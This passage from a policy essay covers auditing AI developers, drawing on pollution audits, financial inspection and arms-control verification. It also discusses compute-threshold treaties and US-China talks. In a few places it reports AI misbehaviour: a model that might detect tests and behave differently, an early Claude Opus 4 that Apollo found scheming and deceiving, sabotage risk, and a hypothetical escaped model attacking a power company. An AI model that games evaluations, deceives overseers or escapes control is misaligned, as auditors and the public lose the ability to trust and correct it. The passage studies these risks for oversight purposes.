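| The released product | How the model behaves and how easily users can get past its safeguards | What the model can do without safeguards |
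| A model before release, with fewer safeguards | Many of its dangerous capabilities | Whether customers will get the same version |
| Internal documents and raw test results | Whether tests took place on time and the developer reported them accurately | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | How managers made decisions and whether anyone objected | Whatever staff do not know or are afraid to say |
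| Internal systems, including logs, training records and weights | Whether controls work and the documents match events | Deleted records, and dangers nobody can yet test for |

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranked by how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and mostly examines a particular system. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information and an assessment of risks across the company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

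Deception is a hard problem even for an auditor with good access. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call it the "Volkswagen problem", after the diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. A developer could give auditors a safer version of its model. To catch this, an auditor would need to compare the version it tested with the one running on the developer's servers. That comparison would not catch a model that detects tests on its own and behaves differently during them.

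Deep access creates risks for the developer too, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, which could happen within days for a frequently updated model.

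### The auditors of Gujarat

Deep access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to report what the client wants to hear. The best evidence comes from audits of polluting factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed how auditors got work and how they were paid.

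Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The rules already contained many of the usual safeguards. Auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports.

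These safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost up to about 40,000 rupees to conduct at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the audit rule and randomly put about half of them under a new system. It had four parts:

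1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

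At the end, the same colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but ordinary audits caught only 7%.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest auditors.

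The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The reform did not get more plants to submit audits. About 30% submitted none in a given year under either system, even though the penalty could be closure. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed price for audits.

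### What carries over to AI

Several safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI, such as accreditation and limits on shopping for a lenient auditor, resemble rules that Gujarat had on paper before the experiment. The experiment suggests such rules fail if the client can still choose and pay the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI. The experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model. There are also few developers to audit, and only six companies signed the White House accord. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so losing one would reduce its work by about 7%. An AI auditor with three developers as clients could lose a third of its income by offending one.

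The few experts also change employers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers.

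Repeat checks would transfer better to AI, provided developers kept the exact version of the model that the auditor had tested. But rechecking one result in five may not be enough. If inspectors choose readings independently at that rate, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance that at least one will be rechecked. Someone auditing an AI developer might need to slant only one important conclusion, which inspectors would have a 20% chance of examining. There are so few developers that a second team could recheck every conclusion that allowed a launch.

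### From Enron to inspections

In finance, companies still pay their own auditors, but an inspector now checks the auditors' work. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron had hidden large debts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Big accounting firms reviewed one another's work at the time, and weeks after the bankruptcy Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte.

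Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to audit clients and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB registers auditors of public companies, sets their standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years. Public companies and brokers fund it through fees. But companies still pay their own auditors. Congress also did not require them to change audit firms periodically, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule.

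Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, so researchers could compare those auditors with foreign auditors who were open to inspection. Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections started, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

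Inspections have not made audits reliably good. The PCAOB estimated that in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. KPMG also cheated by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine and improving the paperwork beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

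China kept PCAOB inspectors out for years. It gave them full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Evidence from financial auditing supports the idea fairly well. But the PCAOB inspects against detailed accounting and auditing standards, and frontier AI has no equivalent.

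### What laws and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 does not require an audit, though the vetoed SB 1047 would have required one every year. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify" and argue that California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment.

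Signatories to the EU Code of Practice generally promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their highest-risk models before release. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may also qualify for it because its terms are too poor to attract a suitable evaluator.

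Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit and publish the report, though each platform chooses and pays its auditor.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, the signatories promised to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan reports that their minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before it has finished the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later check its own work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Doing so would be an opportunity to settle who selects the auditors and who sees their findings.

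### What evaluators have been allowed to see

Outside evaluators have had real access to some models, on terms that vary by agreement. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had several weeks to test it. OpenAI showed METR some of the model's private reasoning and answered questions about its training, though METR had little means of checking the answers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published account.

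Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it in May 2025, and published Apollo's advice. Later that year, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR published a review in which it agreed with the main conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

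Anthropic's disclosures show that a developer may voluntarily publish criticism. But Anthropic could have withheld Apollo's advice, and outsiders would probably never have learned of it. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. When OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident in 2026, the agreement excluded the company's safeguards from the investigation.

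### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR was also at the centre of a dispute about what employees may tell outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

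OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter warned that the dismissals had made former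 colleagues afraid to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

The accounts conflict on the motive but agree on some facts. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about what to share. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more harshly because the disclosures were unwelcome. The messages and the policy would help settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them.

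Whoever is right, the case shows a weakness in any audit that relies on interviews. An employee who cannot tell which answers might get them fired will probably say as little as possible. An audit agreement could prevent much of this problem by listing in advance what staff may tell the auditor and barring the company from punishing anyone who stays within the list.

### Whistleblowers and the limits of SB 53

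Employees can also tell an auditor or a regulator where to look. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned the chairman that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Within days, a lawyer advising Enron noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later gave employees of public companies federal protection if they report fraud against shareholders.

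SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

The main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a contractor who finds a serious flaw, or an engineer on a product team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An older California law protects employees in general if they report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but a developer can take serious risks without breaking any law.

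SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but it does not list outside evaluators. Even if Korbak's account is entirely correct, what he told METR would probably not count as a protected report.

Whistleblowers can't replace auditors, because they come forward only when they happen to see a problem and are willing to risk their careers. A company with no whistleblowers may be safe, or it may have made its staff afraid to report problems.

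### Which parts need to be binding

Some companies will pay for audits even if no law requires them. The Decoder suggests that insurers and business customers could demand audits, and an insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to want the truth. But an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit, so it has little reason to pay for investigating a catastrophe many times larger. Brundage and colleagues add that if only some developers take part, the careful ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the others.

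The case for legal compulsion is strongest for auditors' access to developers' information. Developers have voluntarily shared models and documents when they expected a tolerable result, but a developer with something to hide can refuse or set narrow terms. Auditors need a legal right to examine raw test results and internal logs and to interview staff, and in return they should be bound to strict confidentiality. The EU's AI Office already has some of these powers and could appoint outside experts to use them.

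A developer should not be able to quietly replace an auditor that criticizes it, though auditors need not be chosen at random. An oversight body could approve each auditor for a fixed term. American public companies already have to announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the departing auditor, who must say whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could follow the same rule at very little cost.

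The findings also have to go to somebody with power over the developer. In Gujarat the reports went to a regulator, and plants cut their pollution even though the public did not see the results. Under the White House accord, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Until a regulator receives them, the main conclusions and what the auditor could not examine should be public, and the company should be able to remove only sensitive details. A company that can veto publication can present its good audits as evidence of safety and withhold the rest.

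Who pays auditors matters less if somebody inspects them. American companies still pay their own auditors, and audits seem to have improved after the PCAOB began inspecting audit firms. A central fund to pay evaluators would still be easy to set up for a handful of AI developers, but it would not make the evaluators fully independent. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, yet it still needs their permission to test the next model.

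## Checking agreements between states

A national law can force a company to open its records to an auditor, but no court can force the United States or China to open a data centre to inspectors. If the two governments agreed to limit dangerous AI training, each would want more than the other's word that it was complying. States have faced the same problem with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the results have been very uneven.

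### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It is legally binding and almost every country has joined, but it has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. These declarations are politically but not legally binding, and in most years fewer than half the parties submitted one.

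The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many for an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors exposed the programme and that the convention's procedures failed to detect it.

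In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and laboratory visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but could expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and of the country's defensive research.

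### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has compulsory declarations, routine inspections and a permanent body to run them, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them. Each schedule has its own yearly thresholds.

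| Class | Example | A site must declare above | Routine inspections start above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams for research laboratories | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne (less for a few more toxic chemicals) | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
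| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes (30 for some chemicals) | 200 tonnes |

A plant that makes 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year therefore appears in its government's declaration but gets no routine inspection. At a larger plant, an inspection works like this:

1. The OPCW picks the plant, partly at random, and gives the government at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site or 120 hours for a Schedule 3 site.
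2. Plant staff explain what the site makes and show the inspectors round.
3. The inspectors compare production records with the declaration, examine the equipment and may ask for samples. Above all, they look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.
4. Before leaving, they go through their preliminary findings with the plant. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 at a Schedule 3 site.

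Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of this declared stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

A member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not. The target has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection. No state has ever asked for one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the suspect removed the evidence before the inspectors arrived, their report would help clear it.

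Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from much harsher penalties. Inspectors could properly search for the remaining weapons only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

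Syria is a reasonable example of what the inspection system can and cannot do. Under threat of force, the system removed a large stockpile of chemical weapons from a country at war, but it could not make Syria fully disclose the rest.

### Why the comparison is not a fair test

The chemical convention has a better record than the biological one, but biological work is much harder to inspect. A weapons programme needs tonnes of a chemical agent, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the 10-tonne threshold below which a chemical site matters little. The fermenters that produce a weapon can also produce a vaccine, and staff can sterilise them within hours.

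The great powers also had less to give up. Congress ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, 12 years before the treaty took effect, so the treaty was partly the kind of shallow agreement that Downs and colleagues warned about. States also had a reason to join, because members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. So the treaty might have done fairly well even with weaker inspections.

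Inspectors provided proof of destruction, which the biological convention has never done. Under a 1992 agreement, British and American teams visited some of Russia's civilian biological sites. Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and outsiders still don't know whether it closed everything down.

### Counting plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that both of the other treaties lack. Plutonium doesn't reproduce, and a plant cannot quietly make it vanish, so inspectors can keep accounts of it much as a bank keeps accounts of money. For each period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

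material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors find 502 kg, then 8 kg is missing, roughly the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes a state would need for a first bomb.

A gap in the accounts doesn't prove theft, because nobody can measure plutonium in pipes and liquids exactly. A 1% error on the 300 kg received would explain only 3 kg, so inspectors would want to know more in this case. But a large reprocessing plant can extract 8,000 kg of plutonium from used fuel each year, and a 1% error there is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with cameras, seals and frequent visits.

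The accounts also cover only what a state has declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors in the 1980s and found the material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on a site they had been visiting.

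The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places outside the usual list with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

No state has to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, but it is legally binding on those that do. More than 140 have brought it into force. A country with nothing to hide benefits from reassuring its neighbours, and it may get fewer routine inspections once the IAEA is satisfied that it has no secret nuclear programme. Some suppliers also require the protocol, including Australia, which makes it a condition for selling uranium to states without nuclear weapons. These benefits are least persuasive to the governments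 whose nuclear activities cause the most concern. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and has twice applied it for a few years and then stopped.

Iran's case also shows that an agreement can collapse even when inspections work. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency cannot punish violators, so it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and intensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although IAEA reports had found Iran in compliance, and Iran began to abandon the limits as American sanctions returned.

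### When binding inspections stop

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each from 2018. It let each side make up to 18 inspections a year and required frequent exchanges of data. Each side also watched the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. An earlier treaty, START I, had gone further and let inspectors stay at certain missile plants around the clock to check every departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

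Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia refused to restart them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance anymore. The treaty permitted only one extension, which ran out on 5 February 2026.

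Russia's duty to admit inspectors was as binding as international law can make it. But the commission that handled disputes worked by consensus, so it could not rule against either party. The main penalty available to the United States was to stop cooperating too, and that threat works only while both sides still want the inspections. A treaty between the United States and China would have the same weakness, even if engineers solved the technical problems well.

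### What inspectors could check in AI

A treaty could cover AI chips, the data centres that house them or large training runs. Most proposals start with training runs and set a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than national laws do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^21 operations, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25.

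These numbers matter greatly to inspectors. The next table assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation and draws about 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, including cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in about a month | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 operations | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 10^23 operations | 100 | 140 kilowatts |
| 10^24 operations | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
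| 10^25 operations | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

Satellites would almost certainly detect the construction of a 140-megawatt data centre. A 1.4-megawatt cluster could fit inside an ordinary office or factory, and checking a limit of 10^21 FLOP would mean tracking individual chips. Lower thresholds cover more of the dangerous models but are much harder to verify, so treaty drafters have to trade off coverage against ease of verification.

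A large AI run could also finish between inspections. For plutonium that a state could use directly in a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month. A site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations in three days, so an inspector who visited monthly would have to rely on records of what the chips had done.

Governments could combine four sources of evidence, some of which they already use for other purposes.

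| Source | What it could reveal | State at the end of 2026 | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Chips, data centres and planned training runs | Usable now | Leave something out |
| Inspections | The number and type of chips, their wiring and power supply | Usable now for hardware, much less so for software | Keep a second site secret |
| On-chip records | What the chips computed | Mostly research | Tamper with chips, or use older ones |
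| Intelligence | Large undeclared sites, suspicious purchases, insiders' accounts | Usable now | Spread the work over small sites |

Inspectors could apply the nuclear accounting formula to chips, checking that a country's opening stock plus deliveries, minus exports and scrapped chips, equals its closing stock. They could extend it to computing time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours to account for over 30 days. If the operator can explain 65 million of them, the other 7 million would be enough for a run of about 10^25 operations. But faults and idle machines could easily waste a tenth of the time at an honest data centre, so inspectors would face the same uncertainty as at a big nuclear reprocessing plant.

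Yonadav Shavit described a way to close that gap in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and developers would keep detailed records of their training runs. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to identify the training run it came from, and inspectors would repeat a small part of that run to see whether they got the same result.

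Random sampling greatly reduces the number of chips that inspectors need to check. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling would miss a run that used only unregistered chips, such as smuggled ones, and a register started today would be incomplete from the start. The lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 10,000, which is enough for a run of 10^25 operations in a month.

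In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI by six largely independent methods, from security features in chips to whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat all six. However, many of the tools did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to break them.

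### Proposed treaties

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of government safety institutes would audit the most compute-intensive models, along with their developers' security and management. The institutes could pause a project if they judged its risks unacceptable. The existing institutes in the United States and Britain cannot do that even at home, so both countries would need domestic laws first. The paper also quotes the British institute's view that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government whose leading company failed such a test would therefore have good grounds to dispute the result, whereas a count of the chips in a building would be much harder to dispute.

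Other drafts avoid this problem by banning large runs. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a threshold that some university departments exceed.

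Al Ramiah and colleagues would build some of the limits into the hardware. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working when its licence ran out and restart only with a new one. Another mechanism would let a chip exchange data only with a fixed set of others, which would make it hard to assemble a huge cluster from chips sold for smaller jobs. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to employers withholding tax before paying wages, and verification to auditors checking the accounts afterwards. If the hardware limits worked, a treaty could depend less on catching violations. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computers, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other that power.

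In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, start from what the two governments might accept. They draw on past cooperation to explore how far the countries could verify each other's AI commitments. They argue that verification could let the countries work together on a wider range of shared risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

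### Copies, secrets and the nuclear comparison

Material accounting depends on the fact that plutonium in one place cannot also be in another. Model weights can be copied without changing the original, so an inspector could confirm that a state had deleted a forbidden model from every declared machine and still not know whether an official had kept a copy on a disk. A treaty is therefore far better placed to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to get rid of one afterwards. Chips still matter after training, since a state needs a lot of them to run a large model for many tasks at once, but it may need far fewer than it took to train the model.

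Inspection can also expose secrets, which is partly why the United States rejected the biological protocol. Data centres hold customers' records and perhaps military work, and the training methods that an inspector would need to see are among a developer's most valuable assets. Arms control has found ways round similar problems, such as having New START inspectors count warheads under covers that hid their design. Counting chips would reveal fairly little, but Shavit's scheme requires inspectors to repeat part of a training run. They could do this inside the host country, on a sealed computer that would report only whether the fingerprints matched. Nobody has yet built one that two rival governments trust.

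Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept as much transparency as they think the danger justifies. If so, engineers can make a treaty easier to accept, but governments will still have to believe that the risk is serious.

Many critics think comparing AI with nuclear weapons is a mistake. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections. A nuclear weapon is a specific military device, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies do much of the research, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

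Hatz accepts most of these differences but replies that they can make a comparison useful, because treaty drafters can learn from seeing where a nuclear method would fail for AI. For example, material accounting fails for model weights, which is a reason for drafters to concentrate on chips.

The nuclear analogy also shows how politics can prevent an agreement. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union refused because, according to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses, it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came about only after both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement on AI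 is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

A chip register could meet the same suspicion as the Baruch Plan. The United States is best placed to set one up, but it already uses its knowledge of the supply chain to keep advanced chips from China. Chinese officials would want to know whether a list of their data centres would be used for a safety treaty or for the next round of export controls.

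Revising the rules could be as hard as agreeing on them. Miotti and Wasil want parties to review their threshold at least once a year as training becomes more efficient. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, and Russia has faced accusations of blocking updates to its lists. Under the same rule, a single party to a compute treaty could block updates to the threshold, which might soon no longer cover the dangerous models.

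Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for stability without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, as it is called, rival states would refrain from rushing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centres. This needs no inspectors, but each state would still have to know what the other was training. A wrong guess could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

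### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has announced negotiations on inspections. Their contacts in late 2026 have produced a dialogue, an emergency channel and an understanding about military AI, none of which includes a way to check compliance.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue to meet in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, but that the summit brought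 no major breakthroughs.

The United States and China even used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on AI that would cover benefits as well as risks.

In November Bessent set out plans to share testing methods and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place.

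An alert channel has a fair chance of working without a legal duty to use it, at least for some incidents. If a Chinese model escaped and attacked an American power company, Beijing would have a strong interest in telling Washington that it had not ordered the attack. Like the companies, it would have much less reason to report an escape that no outsider had noticed. A government can also decline to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

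States have quickly made warnings compulsory before, after an accident that embarrassed a government more than any AI accident has so far. In 1986, the Chernobyl reactor released radiation over much of Europe, and Swedish instruments detected it before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Five months after the disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires its parties to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could seriously affect another country.

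Sharing testing methods could be harder than sharing warnings. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that more complex safety technologies required closer technical work and more trust, since each side risked revealing sensitive information. A general guide to designing tests would reveal little, but the questions in a good test for biological weapons could reveal which steps American experts consider hardest.

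Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose a minor target by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

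A promise between two states to require human approval for strikes would be extremely hard to verify. A weapon that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the requirement overnight. Even with full access, an inspector could not tell whether an officer in a future war would consider the machine's advice or approve it in two seconds. The promise may still be worth making, because both armed forces have their own reasons to fear a machine that starts a war by mistake.

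The two countries kept competing throughout. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the competition would not affect the military agreement.

### The UN panel and dialogue

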